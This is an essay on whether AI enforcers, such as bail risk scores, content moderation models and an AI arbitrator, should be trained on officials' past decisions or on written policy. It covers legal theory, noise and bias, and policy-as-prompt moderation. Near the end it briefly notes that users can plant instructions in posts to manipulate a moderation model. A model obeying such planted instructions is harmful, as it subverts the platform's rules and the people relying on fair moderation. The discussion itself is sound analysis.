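# Should AI enforcers learn from officials' past decisions or from the written rules?

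## What AI enforcers are and what they can learn from

An AI enforcer is a system that decides, or recommends, whether someone has broken a rule and what the consequence should be. Courts, social media platforms and arbitration bodies already use such systems, with varying amounts of human review. Their builders need a standard for what counts as a violation, and the two obvious sources are the decision log and the written policy. The decision log is the stored record of officials' past enforcement decisions and the facts noted with them. The written policy is the text of the rules, from statutes to a platform's internal guidelines.

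The log of officials' past decisions often doesn't match the written rules. Officials have discretion to let a violation go or to choose how severely to treat it. They also apply tacit norms, which are standards the office follows in practice but the rules don't state. The log contains traces of this discretion and these norms, mixed with officials' prejudices and bad days, while the rules leave most of this out. So whether an AI enforcer learns from the log or the rules changes what it enforces.

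### Three systems in use

Courts in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties in other US states, use a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release someone before trial. APPR, the project that supports courts using the tool, explains the method in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed hearings, to estimate how likely the person is to miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome being estimated. A recent missed hearing adds to the missed-hearing score, but age does not. The points for missed hearings and new arrests become scores on scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violence become a yes-or-no flag.

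The PSA's developers derived its point values from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. To turn scores into recommendations, each jurisdiction writes a matrix linking them to release conditions, and the judge makes the decision. The PSA is an edge case of an AI enforcer because it is a fixed table of points and bears on what should follow an accusation, not on whether the accused did it. But its weights come from records of past defendants, which is what matters for the choice between learning from past decisions and learning from written rules.

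A system that removes posts fits the definition more clearly. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would move much of its content enforcement to more advanced AI. The new tools run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to understand and produce language, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta reports that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. To count mistakes, someone had to decide which removals were correct, and they could have done so by asking what experienced reviewers would have done or what the company's published standards require.

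The third example, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, proposes a ruling. If both sides of a construction dispute opt in, they submit their documents and check the system's summaries of them. The system then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, which the parties never see, revises it where necessary and issues the final version. According to the association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system was trained on the association's own past construction awards (over 1,500 of them, by the law firm Gowling WLG's count) and refined with examples that experts had labelled.

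Prosecutors in Buenos Aires have a tool called Prometea that relies on precedent even more directly. According to Apolitical's *Prometea*, it searches for earlier cases whose facts most closely match the new one and drafts an opinion with the same result, but the prosecutor makes the decision. It was trained on about 300,000 scanned court documents, only about 2,000 of which were rulings.

AI enforcers can also police other AI models. OpenAI uses a tool called Safety Reasoner to check its own models' output and to block unsafe images and video during generation. In some launches, as much as 16% of computing power went to such checking, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). People who build such tools face the same choice between past judgments and policy text.

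### Labels, and models that take the policy as input

Until recently, the usual way to build an AI enforcer was supervised training. The builder collects examples and labels each with the answer the model should learn to give. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A model trained this way to sort cases into categories is called a classifier. The procedure is the same whatever the labels record, and the model learns to predict whatever that is. A decision-trained model has labels that record officials' decisions, such as whether an inspector issued a fine, while an outcome-trained model has labels that record later events, such as whether a defendant missed a hearing.

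On platforms, the written policy enters this process indirectly. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which policy staff write guidelines, human annotators apply them to a large set of posts, and engineers train a classifier on the results. The classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled as violations have in common. Annotators disagree, so some labels are inconsistent. When the platform changes a guideline, the existing labels still reflect the old rule, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling all the posts is often impractical.

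Computers could apply rules long before this, but only after a programmer had made the rule exact. Early moderation tools looked for listed keywords or the digital fingerprints of known files, and they missed content that had been slightly altered. Later classifiers handled context and sarcasm much better but still needed labelled examples. None of these tools could apply a written paragraph forbidding posts that demean people for a disability to a post unlike any in its training data.

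Language models can apply a written policy directly. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) describes the simplest method, which is to put the policy in the prompt (the text that the model receives as input) together with the post. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Meta, acknowledged that the models of early 2024 were brittle, tended to lose track of long instructions, and were too slow and expensive for live moderation. By October 2025, OpenAI was releasing free models designed for this job. They take a policy and a piece of content and return a classification with the reasoning behind it, so changing a rule means editing the policy, with no retraining. OpenAI conceded in the same release that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better on complex risks.

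A model of this sort is called a rule-reading model because it works from written rules when it decides a case, though people's judgments may have shaped it during training. For example, OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments on how a policy applied.

### Notation

Five symbols distinguish the alternatives. They adapt the set-up in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020), in which two economists model police searches for contraband.

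- *x* is what the file records about a case. For a search this might be the time, the place and the person's age.
- *u* is what the official saw but did not record, such as the way the person behaved.
- *D* is the official's decision: 1 for acting (searching, fining, removing), 0 for not acting.
- *R*(*x*) is the verdict of the written rule on the recorded facts: 1 for a violation, 0 for none. (Rambachan and Roth use the letter R for race.)
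- *Y* is a later outcome, such as whether the search turned up contraband or whether the defendant came to court.

A decision-trained model estimates E[*D*|*x*], the average of *D* over past cases with the record *x*. Because *D* is either 0 or 1, this average is just the share of such cases in which officials acted. Officials decided on *x* and *u* together, however, and so

E[*D*|*x*] = E[ E[*D*|*x*,*u*] | *x* ].

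The model's estimate blends what officials did across all the unrecorded circumstances, *u*, that accompanied files like this one. In pretrial release, *u* can include a lot. APPR points out that judges typically have the strength of the evidence, the person's housing and work, the arresting officer's report and the lawyers' arguments. None of these is among the nine facts in the score.

An outcome-trained model estimates E[*Y*|*x*], but only on the cases where someone observed *Y*. If contraband is discovered only through searches, the model is estimating E[*Y*|*x*, *D*=1]. Bail is the reverse, since only defendants whom the judge released can miss a hearing. In both settings, outcomes are recorded only for cases in which officials took a certain action, which is known as the selective labels problem. The outcome itself can also depend on officials' choices. For the PSA, a failure to appear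 means that the person missed a hearing *and* that the court responded with a warrant or something similar.

A rule-reading model approximates *R*(*x*) without needing past cases, but it does need a complete file. If the rule exempts anyone with a reasonable excuse and nobody recorded the excuse, neither a person nor a machine can work out the right verdict from the file.

The three estimates can differ widely, as an invented case shows. Suppose a food-safety rule imposes a fine on any restaurant whose fridge is warmer than 5°C. The log contains 100 files that each record a fridge at 7°C and no earlier violations. Inspectors fined 20 of these restaurants. They let the other 80 off with a warning, mostly because they saw that the fridge door was open during a delivery, but they did not write this down. Only the fined restaurants got a second visit, and 12 of the 20 failed it. Now a new file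 arrives with the same record.

The rule-reading model returns *R*(*x*) = 1, a violation, so the restaurant pays a fine. The decision-trained model returns 0.2, meaning that an inspector would probably give a warning. The outcome-trained model returns 12/20, or 0.6, meaning that the restaurant is more likely than not to fail again. The 0.6 is misleading because it covers only the 20 restaurants that inspectors revisited. If they had revisited the other 80 and found only 4 failures, the rate for files like this one would have been 16 in 100. Yet none of the models has malfunctioned, since each output is a reasonable result for what that model was built to do.

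### Why decisions depart from the rule

In the 80 warnings, *D* is 0 although *R*(*x*) is 1. Departures like these can come from legitimate discretion, bias or noise. Discretion is legitimate when the office would defend the official's reason if asked, as with the open fridge door. Bias pushes decisions in a consistent direction for a reason the office would reject, such as dislike of a neighbourhood. Noise is random variation between officials or in one official's decisions from day to day.

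Rambachan and Roth's officer has a place for each of these. In the noisy version of their model the officer searches someone when

E[*Y*|*x*,*u*,*g*] + ε ≥ *c* − τ*g*,

where *g* is 1 for members of a disfavoured group and 0 for everyone else. The officer estimates the chance of contraband from everything in view and searches if it exceeds the cost *c* of a search. Informed judgment enters through *u*. Bias is τ, which lowers the bar for one group. Noise is ε, a random error in the officer's estimate.

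The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias is the average of people's errors and noise is the variability of those errors. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. This equation requires a correct answer to measure errors against, and in enforcement that answer is often disputed. Anyone who treats *R*(*x*) as the correct answer will count every act of leniency as an error, even when the leniency is sensible.

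Noise can be large. In a study of criminal sentencing cited in *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. The book divides noise by its origin. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Occasion noise arises because the same judge decides differently when tired or in a hurry. Pattern noise, often the largest part according to the book, arises because judges differ in which offences and offenders they treat harshly. Pattern noise reflects a judge's own values, so it can't be sharply separated from discretion. What a judge regards as a considered view about repeat offenders may be unwanted variation for the court as a whole.

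Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, counts the removal of noise among the main attractions of algorithms for public agencies, whose prosecutors and adjudicators can be biased, noisy or both. A decision-trained model removes noise in one sense, because it gives identical files the same answer. But averaging over *u* removes both the inspector's bad mood and the inspector's response to the open door. Rambachan and Roth prove that a consistent bias remains after the averaging, at least where the label is the decision itself.

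The log alone is not enough to tell the three apart. Suppose that, with identical records, inspectors fine 40% of restaurants on the north side of town and 20% on the south side. Deliveries on the south side may tend to coincide with inspections, and inspectors may rightly allow for that. Inspectors may dislike the north side. Or one strict inspector may cover the north side, in which case a model with the address in *x* will learn that inspector's strictness as if it were a fact about the neighbourhood. The log would contain the same values of *x* and *D* in each case. More generally, a consistent gap between practice and the written rules may reflect prejudice or a sound unwritten norm, and inconsistent decisions on similar files may reflect moodiness or close attention to details that nobody recorded.

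More entries of the same kind would not help. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise cannot be identified in any single judgment. His remedy is a noise audit, in which several officials independently judge the same realistic case and the auditor measures how far their answers spread, without needing to know the right answer. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, and the audit found a figure closer to 55%. Because everyone in the audit receives the same information, differences in *u* cannot explain the spread. In an ordinary log, usually only one official judges each case, and only once. An agency could extend the audit to test for bias by changing only the restaurant's address between otherwise identical cases, and it could record some of *u* by requiring inspectors to give a reason for each warning.

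## The case for learning from officials' decisions

The decision log reflects prejudice and bad moods as well as judgment, so anyone who wants to train an enforcer on it has to explain why it is worth learning from. The argument is roughly that written rules leave many cases open and officials settle them. Their decisions become the policy that people live under, which is often milder than the written rules, as their drafters expected. A model can recover that policy from the log and apply it more consistently than the officials did. The premises come from lawyers, a political scientist and psychologists, most of whom never considered training a machine on past decisions.

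### The unclear edges of rules

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Nobody can deduce the answer to these cases from the rule, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

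A more detailed rule would help only up to a point. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart attributes this "open texture" of rules to two human limits. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from a park chose quiet over cars but never considered whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars, so they had no intention on that point for a reader to find. The first official who rules on a toy car makes that choice, which makes the rule's aim a little more definite. Rules of interpretation can't remove the need for such choices, because they also consist of general words.

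The best argument for treating officials' past decisions as an authority is that they can contain answers missing from the written rules. This argument is strongest for rules whose application is unclear in nearly every case, such as a duty to take "reasonable care" or to charge a "fair rate". A model given only those words has little to apply, while a record of several thousand negligence rulings shows which precautions courts have expected and from whom. The absence of a clear rule doesn't make such rulings arbitrary. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart described discretion in a 1956 essay as reasoned and constrained, halfway between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule.

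But Hart also thought that most applications of a rule are easy. He aimed the park example at the American legal realists, who he thought mistook hard appeals for the whole of law. Some realists were aware of this danger. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, quotes the realist Karl Llewellyn, who said that litigated cases are to ordinary disputes what "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. A log of court rulings therefore over-represents the penumbra. A log of parking tickets, by contrast, probably contains mostly plain cases, for which the text would have worked just as well.

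The American law professor Lon Fuller doubted that even the core cases were clear. In reply to Hart, he imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. His example is often used against literal readings, but it gives limited support for learning from the log, because a model trained on a thousand past decisions about cars and vans would also keep the truck out.

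Examples have open texture too, so a log of past decisions is incomplete, as the written rules are. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. He guesses well because he already knows what sort of thing adults care about in a church. A model trained on decisions lacks that background and will use any recorded detail that helps it to predict, as with the strict inspector whose habits looked like a fact about the north side of town. Hart thought that a rule's wording limits which features are relevant more firmly than a precedent does.

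### Officials as policymakers

Even when the written rules clearly settle a case, officials may decide it differently. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) studied the public employees who deal with people directly, such as teachers, police officers and social workers. They are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances, but they have too many people to deal with, so they develop routines for handling them in bulk. Lipsky argues that these workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

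Seventy years earlier, the American jurist Roscoe Pound had contrasted "law in books", the written statutes, with "law in action", the way courts interpret and apply them. In his essay, which appeared in French as *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* (2022), he blamed much of the gap on the statutes, which he thought were often too harsh, inadequate or out of date.

If Lipsky and Pound are right, an enforcer that ignores practice changes the policy. Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to report a change of income "promptly", and its clerks have long accepted anything within 30 days. Claimants plan around the 30 days. A model that follows only the written rule and treats ten days as late would impose a new, stricter rule that nobody had voted for or announced. The 30-day limit is a tacit norm, and the log may be the only record of it.

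But illegal practices leave the same kind of record. Lipsky doesn't approve of everything he describes, and says that service agencies consistently favour some clients over others even where the regulations forbid it. Police recruits learn that they can stop young people in certain neighbourhoods and look for guns or drugs, with no grounds beyond age, race and place. That routine is public policy in Lipsky's sense, just as the 30 days are, because he uses the term for what agencies do, whether or not they have a right to do it. Anyone who trains on the log therefore needs an argument from outside the log for why a given practice should continue.

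### Law as a prediction

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes offered a way round this objection by denying that there is any law apart from what courts do. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he asks his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone with no interest in morality who wants to stay out of prison and keep his money. This man cares only about what the courts are likely to do. Holmes agrees with him and defines the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". In his view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they behave in a certain way.

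Some of Holmes's lecture reads like a plan for a model trained on decisions. He says a lawyer preparing a case leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because courts will act the same way whatever the client wore. He also claims that one generation's case reports restate nearly all of the law, so lawyers could rebuild it from them if everything earlier burned. He expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

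*The Legal Singularity* (2023), by the legal scholars Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, is the modern version of this hope. According to Markou's summary in *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), they regard legal uncertainty as a main source of injustice because it makes advice expensive and lets powerful people exploit unclear rules. They expect prediction to reduce this uncertainty until practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer, a state they call "functional completeness". Their proof of concept is a set of models that predict outcomes with over 90% accuracy under the economic substance doctrine, which US courts use to disregard deals that have no real purpose besides saving tax. This is some evidence for their view, because the doctrine is about as open to interpretation as law gets, and no model could have done so well if judges had been deciding these cases on whim.

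Markou, a critic of the project, objects that machine learning handles changes in the law poorly. When a higher court overrules a precedent, a single decision displaces all the earlier ones. Markou quotes the computer scientist Reuben Binns's point that in machine learning, fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". If 1,000 old cases went one way and yesterday's ruling went the other, a model that simply averages them will still put the chance of the old result at 99.9%. Engineers can discard or reweight the old cases, but someone must first read the new ruling and decide which old cases it affects. Markou also doubts that discretion would disappear. He thinks it would move to the people who choose the model's inputs, training cases and thresholds.

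Hart's objection to Holmes would apply even to a perfect predictor. In Hart's example, the players of a game first keep score themselves and later appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final. The score is then, in one sense, whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule, not to predict anyone's ruling, and can still get it wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, the players would have a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and no ruling could be a mistake. Hart accepted that judges have some discretion, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, and denied only that it is this broad.

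An enforcer that counts as correct whenever it agrees with past officials comes close to playing scorer's discretion. If inspectors used to fine restaurants wrongly, the accurate prediction is another wrongful fine. That prediction is useful to a lawyer advising a restaurant, but an owner who has been fined wants to know what the restaurant did wrong, and "inspectors usually fine places with files like yours" doesn't answer that. Holmes would have had some sympathy, since he called it "revolting" to have no better reason for a rule than that it was laid down under Henry IV, and worse if the rule survives by "blind imitation of the past". His theory of law as prediction works well for a system that gives advice, but it doesn't supply the reasons that a system issuing fines needs to give.

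### Laws written for partial enforcement

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) offers a reason to learn from officials' past decisions even when the written rule is as clear as a speed limit. Enforcing a law used to take officers, money and time, so officials caught only a fraction of violations and let some of those go. Legislators knew this and probably set limits and penalties with it in mind. Once a machine can detect and punish every violation at almost no cost, the same written rule becomes much harsher in practice.

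Automated enforcement of a written speed limit can be much harsher than police enforcement. A police officer measures a car's speed once as it passes and stops the driver if it exceeds the officer's own threshold. An automated system could measure continuously and issue a ticket each time the speed went over the limit. In an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits, a typical driver could collect over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. The route was a commute with at most two police cars along it on any day, and often none. It is hard to believe that any legislature intended drivers to be ticketed this often.

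Hartzog and colleagues propose that an agency which automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep people, and some inefficiency, at another. They cite a journalist's account of Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who checks the cases that the city's red-light cameras send him, about 40 on a typical morning. He rejects roughly a fifth of them because the photo is poor, another vehicle hides the line or the call is too close. Hartzog and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should train a model on police records. Using their argument to support that requires the further assumption that a model could learn when an officer like Silva would reject a case.

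That step is harder than it looks. Silva's rejections would make good training data because the system has a record of every case he saw. A roadside officer who lets a speeding car go by usually writes nothing down. The lowest speeds on the tickets suggest the speed at which officers start writing them, but most of the leniency is never logged. Even a complete log can omit the reasons for decisions. In the earlier fridge example, inspectors fined 20 of 100 restaurants with identical files and let the others off because of open doors. A system that acts only when a fine is more likely than not would fine none of the next 100. One that picked 20 at random would keep the rate but would choose them without regard to the open doors.

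The historical claim is also weaker than the arithmetic. Hartzog and colleagues infer from the cost of enforcement that lawmakers assumed leniency, which is plausible for speed limits but less so for laws against fraud or assault, where officials miss offences because they can't find them. Partial enforcement can also be unequal. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that keeping police discretion means keeping its known problems, and they quote the law professor Elizabeth Joh on the stereotyping of minority drivers. Joh points out that officers often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes, so automatic ticketing could remove a major opportunity for abuse. A legislature that wanted leniency without the abuse could write it into the law, for example as a margin above the speed limit. Until it does, the argument is a good reason not to fully enforce an old law, but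 a weaker reason to copy officers' particular pattern of leniency.

### Copying an official without the noise

A decision-trained model might do the officials' job better than they do. Psychologists found decades ago that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. They call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. The formula can do better because it consistently applies a sensible policy that the expert applies unevenly.

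In an invented example, an inspector sets four different fines for four restaurants with identical files, and a model trained on these cases learns the average fine, $240.

| Restaurant | Inspector's fine | Model's fine | Correct fine if the inspector's mood caused the variation | Correct fine if unrecorded facts caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $190 | $240 | $200 | $150 |
| B | $290 | $240 | $200 | $250 |
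| C | $340 | $240 | $200 | $300 |
| D | $140 | $240 | $200 | $100 |

Suppose first that the restaurants were alike in every way that matters, so that each deserved a fine of $200. The inspector's errors are then −10, 90, 140 and −60 dollars, giving a mean squared error of 7,850. The model is wrong by $40 every time, so its mean squared error is 1,600. The difference of 6,250 is due to the inspector's noise, all of which the model has removed.

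The ranking reverses if the inspector was responding to real differences that were not recorded in the file, and the correct fines were those in the last column. The inspector is then wrong by 40 each time and scores 1,600. The model's errors are 90, −10, −60 and 140, so it scores 7,850. The log and the model are the same in both versions.

More generally, let *b* be the inspector's average bias, *N* the variance of the inspector's noise and *V* the variance in the correct fine that comes from unrecorded facts. If the inspector reads those facts perfectly and the noise is unrelated to them, the mean squared errors are

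inspector: *b*² + *N*  
model: *b*² + *V*.

The model wins when *N* is larger than *V*, that is, when moods matter more than whatever the official noticed and didn't write down.

In the classic study *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a linear formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians, who had used personality-test scores to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' at 0.31. The gain is real but small, and the conditions favoured the formulas because the clinicians saw only the test scores, which kept *V* close to zero by design. A later study applied the same idea to bail judges, who see far more than the file.

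Where officials meet people face to face, *V* can be substantial. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an algorithm that flagged at-risk students. They tested whether an adviser's choice of intervention was still related to a student's later results after accounting for everything the algorithm could have known. They estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm lacked, and the advisers' notes mention money problems, career goals and troubles at home. However, an intervention can pass this test without being expert, and the researchers prove that observational data alone can never show expertise of this kind. College advising also isn't enforcement, but a benefits officer or a food inspector learns the same sorts of things in conversation, and a model trained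 on structured records would miss them.

Bootstrapping doesn't reduce the bias, *b*, because a consistent bias remains after averaging. Pooling many inspectors' decisions doesn't help either if they share the bias. The model also applies the bias every time, whereas a biased inspector's noise lets some people off by luck.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported a further difficulty in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He replaced the weights in the clinicians' formulas with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. The random formulas correlated 0.30 on average with the diagnoses, almost the same as the formulas fitted to the experts, and formulas that weighted every score equally reached 0.34. Most of the benefit came from applying some reasonable formula consistently, and little came from the clinicians' knowledge of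 how to weigh the scores. A points table that a committee wrote without looking at past decisions would have much the same advantage over an official whose decisions vary with mood.

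## The case for learning from the written rules

If most of the benefit of a formula comes from applying it consistently, an agency may as well apply one that the public can read. The case for the written policy rests on four claims. First, an authority can fairly punish people only under rules they could have known. Second, similar cases deserve similar treatment, and loose discretion allows unequal treatment. Third, an agency can amend a text in a day, while its decision log reflects the old rule for much longer. Fourth, someone who knows which clause they supposedly broke can check and dispute the verdict. The first two claims come mostly from legal writers of the 1960s. The third became realistic for vaguely worded policies only when language models could read them.

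### Rules that people could have known

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by Fuller, who also imagined the truck on a pedestal, is the classic account of the first claim. It tells the story of Rex, a king who keeps failing to make law, for example by issuing rules that are retroactive or impossible to obey. Fuller draws eight principles from these failures. Harmon's *Declaring Law* (2025) lists them in plain words: laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, feasible, fairly stable and not retroactive, and officials must enforce them as written, a principle known as congruence.

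Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) quotes a passage in which Fuller denies that anyone could have a moral obligation to obey a secret rule. He thought that governing by rules means treating people as able to understand and follow them, so judging someone by an unpublished law shows "indifference to his powers of self-determination".

A decision-trained model's standard consists of numerical weights, which even its builders usually can't turn into a sentence that a restaurant owner could follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), laws set requirements for citizens and also instruct officials on what to do when citizens don't comply. A secret law can still instruct officials. A decision-trained model is much like a secret law, since it gives the agency a verdict on every restaurant but doesn't tell owners what temperature to aim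 for.

Enforcement should also match the published rules, a requirement known as congruence. Suppose the published limit for a fridge is 5°C, but a model trained on lenient inspectors' decisions recommends fines only above 8°C. Owners who believed the published rule paid for better fridges than they needed to avoid a fine, while owners with a friend in the inspectorate could learn the real limit and save the money.

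Fuller (1958) was also dismissive of Holmes's idea that law is a prediction of what courts will do. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* lists "a prediction of the future incidence of state force" and "a pattern of official behavior" among "definitional fiats", definitions that theorists lay down without explaining what purpose they serve.

Hart replied that the eight principles are only rules of efficiency. He pointed out that a poisoner could follow similar rules, and nobody would call them a morality of poisoning. His objection does little to weaken the argument for written rules, because an agency that wants people to comply has to tell them what compliance requires, whether its reasons are moral or practical.

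A better objection comes from Fuller himself. He adds that governments must also respect "justified expectations" that their own practice has created in situations no announced rule controls (1969 edition, quoted by DBx (2021) on the blog Café Hayek). The benefits office whose clerks accepted anything within 30 days as "prompt" created such an expectation. A model that interpreted "promptly" from the text alone and rejected claimants on day ten would fail Fuller's test. The fridge limit is different because an announced rule does control it. Where practice has filled a gap in the text, the agency can satisfy Fuller by writing the practice, here the 30 days, into the rules, but someone has to study the log first.

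Fuller does not support literal reading either. Harmon gives two versions of congruence. Under the first, officials should administer a rule consistently with its purpose, and under the second, they should enforce it as written. A model that kept the memorial truck out of the park would satisfy the second and probably fail the first.

### Leniency and equal treatment

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer, made the argument about equal treatment in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). According to *Culp*, Reiss's sceptical review of the book (1970), Davis believed that officials do reasonably well where rules guide them, and that the greatest injustice occurs where rules offer little or no guidance, because emotion and favouritism can then settle the result. In Davis's words, "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". His argument counters the view that officials'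 leniency is valuable knowledge. An officer who may let drivers off may also choose which ones, and a driver who gets a warning has no reason to complain that others got tickets.

Davis wanted to keep discretion but confine it with rules, structure it by making the process open, and check it through supervision and review. In *Discretionary Justice*, a much warmer review, Remington stresses Davis's view that every kind of decision has an optimum point between strict rules and total discretion. Davis also thought the police make far more discretionary decisions about individuals than any other administrators do.

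The notation from earlier helps to show what a written rule adds. Split the file *x* into *r*, the facts that the rule mentions, and *s*, everything else, such as the restaurant's address. The rule's verdict depends only on *r*, so for any two addresses *s* and *s*′,

R(*r*, *s*) = R(*r*, *s*′).

The decision-trained model's estimate, E[*D*|*r*,*s*], can vary with *s* even when *r* is the same. If inspectors fined 40% of north-side restaurants and 20% of south-side restaurants with the same fridge temperature, the model will return 0.4 for the north side and 0.2 for the south side.

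This advantage is narrower than "treating like cases alike" suggests. *Luck or Law*, a manuscript that Hessick (2026) discusses, distinguishes discriminatory decisions (based on race, say), arbitrary ones (based on a defendant's name) and random ones (based on a coin flip). Like the written rule, a model trained on past decisions removes the random ones, so the rule does better only on the other two, by limiting which facts may count.

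Even then, the rule's limit may not hold for the model that reads it. A sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the user's name, bio, stated country and number of followers alongside the post. Any of these could affect a model's verdict even if the policy mentions none of them. The operator can leave out details the policy doesn't need, or rerun the same post with a different account attached to see whether the verdict changes.

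Reiss's main complaint was that Davis had no evidence, such as before-and-after studies, that tighter rules produced more justice. Reiss also suspected that rules create discretion, because officials with more rules have more choice about which to apply. He added that every enforcement body has to select its cases. Even if a model applies the written rules evenly to the posts it receives, user reports determine which posts those are, and those reports are far from even-handed.

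### Putting the policy in the prompt

The fullest statement of the text-based approach for platforms is the "policy-as-prompt" framework of Palla and colleagues, all of whom worked at Spotify. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* gives the form of it. The prompt *q* joins an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and a piece of content *C*, and the model estimates

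Pr(*C* violates *P* | *q*), where *q* = (*I*, *P*, *C*).

A conventional classifier receives only *C*, and its version of *P* is fixed in the weights until someone retrains it. With policy-as-prompt, the operator can change *P* from one post to the next and add examples of allowed and forbidden content if the wording alone isn't enough.

Palla and colleagues favour the approach but list five challenges:

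1. The prompt has to convey the whole meaning of the policy. In a large labelled dataset, individual misunderstandings partly average out, and a prompt offers no such cushion.
2. Models react to the layout and phrasing of a policy as well as to its meaning.
3. Policy staff may start to prefer rules that a model handles easily over rules that suit the problem. The paper calls this technological determinism.
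4. Engineers who write prompts end up making policy, often without training in it, and policy writers have to learn how models behave.
5. When a decision is wrong, nobody can easily tell whether the policy's wording, the model's reading of it or a combination of the two was at fault.

Palla and colleagues tested the second challenge with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,115 requests for playlists that moderators at a music platform had labelled. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning roughly constant. A version with headings and bullet points did best, and a wordy version did worst. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were each right about 79% of the time, but they gave different answers to some of the same requests. Switching between these two would not noticeably change the platform's accuracy figures, but it would change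 which users had their requests blocked.

Larger models were less sensitive to style, though not immune. The problem has persisted beyond the models in that test, and *Case as Judge* (2026), from November, still lists it as one reason to seek an alternative to prompting. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that users can plant instructions in their posts to manipulate the model, and concludes that a policy in a prompt isn't stable enough on its own to provide the control it seems to offer.

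### Rules, standards and the person who writes the prompt

The case for learning from the text is stronger for some texts than for others. Lawyers distinguish rules in the narrow sense, which have a precise trigger, from standards, which call for judgment. A limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Legislators use standards where the right answer depends on circumstances they can't list in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Friedrich Hayek thought one could write a history of the rule of law's decline by tracing the spread of such "vague formulas".

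A driver can read "reasonable speed" and still not know whether 45 km/h in heavy rain is legal. Two officers can apply the phrase in good faith and disagree, and a ticket that cites it gives the driver little to check. So publicity, equal treatment and the chance to dispute a verdict are all worth less when the text is a standard like this. A model that receives only the phrase has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training or from definitions that someone adds to the prompt.

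Whoever adds the details to written rules has a lot of power. Willner and Chakrabarti found that when a hate-speech policy didn't define which groups it protected, the model might leave out gender or extend protection to hobbyists. Their sample policy protects caste and serious disease but not profession or political party, and it exempts slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Reasonable people disagree about all these choices. Even the order of the categories matters, because the model tends to put a post in the first one that fits. Willner and Chakrabarti advise moving a category up the document if missing it would have serious consequences, but a user reading the policy would assume the order was only a matter of layout.

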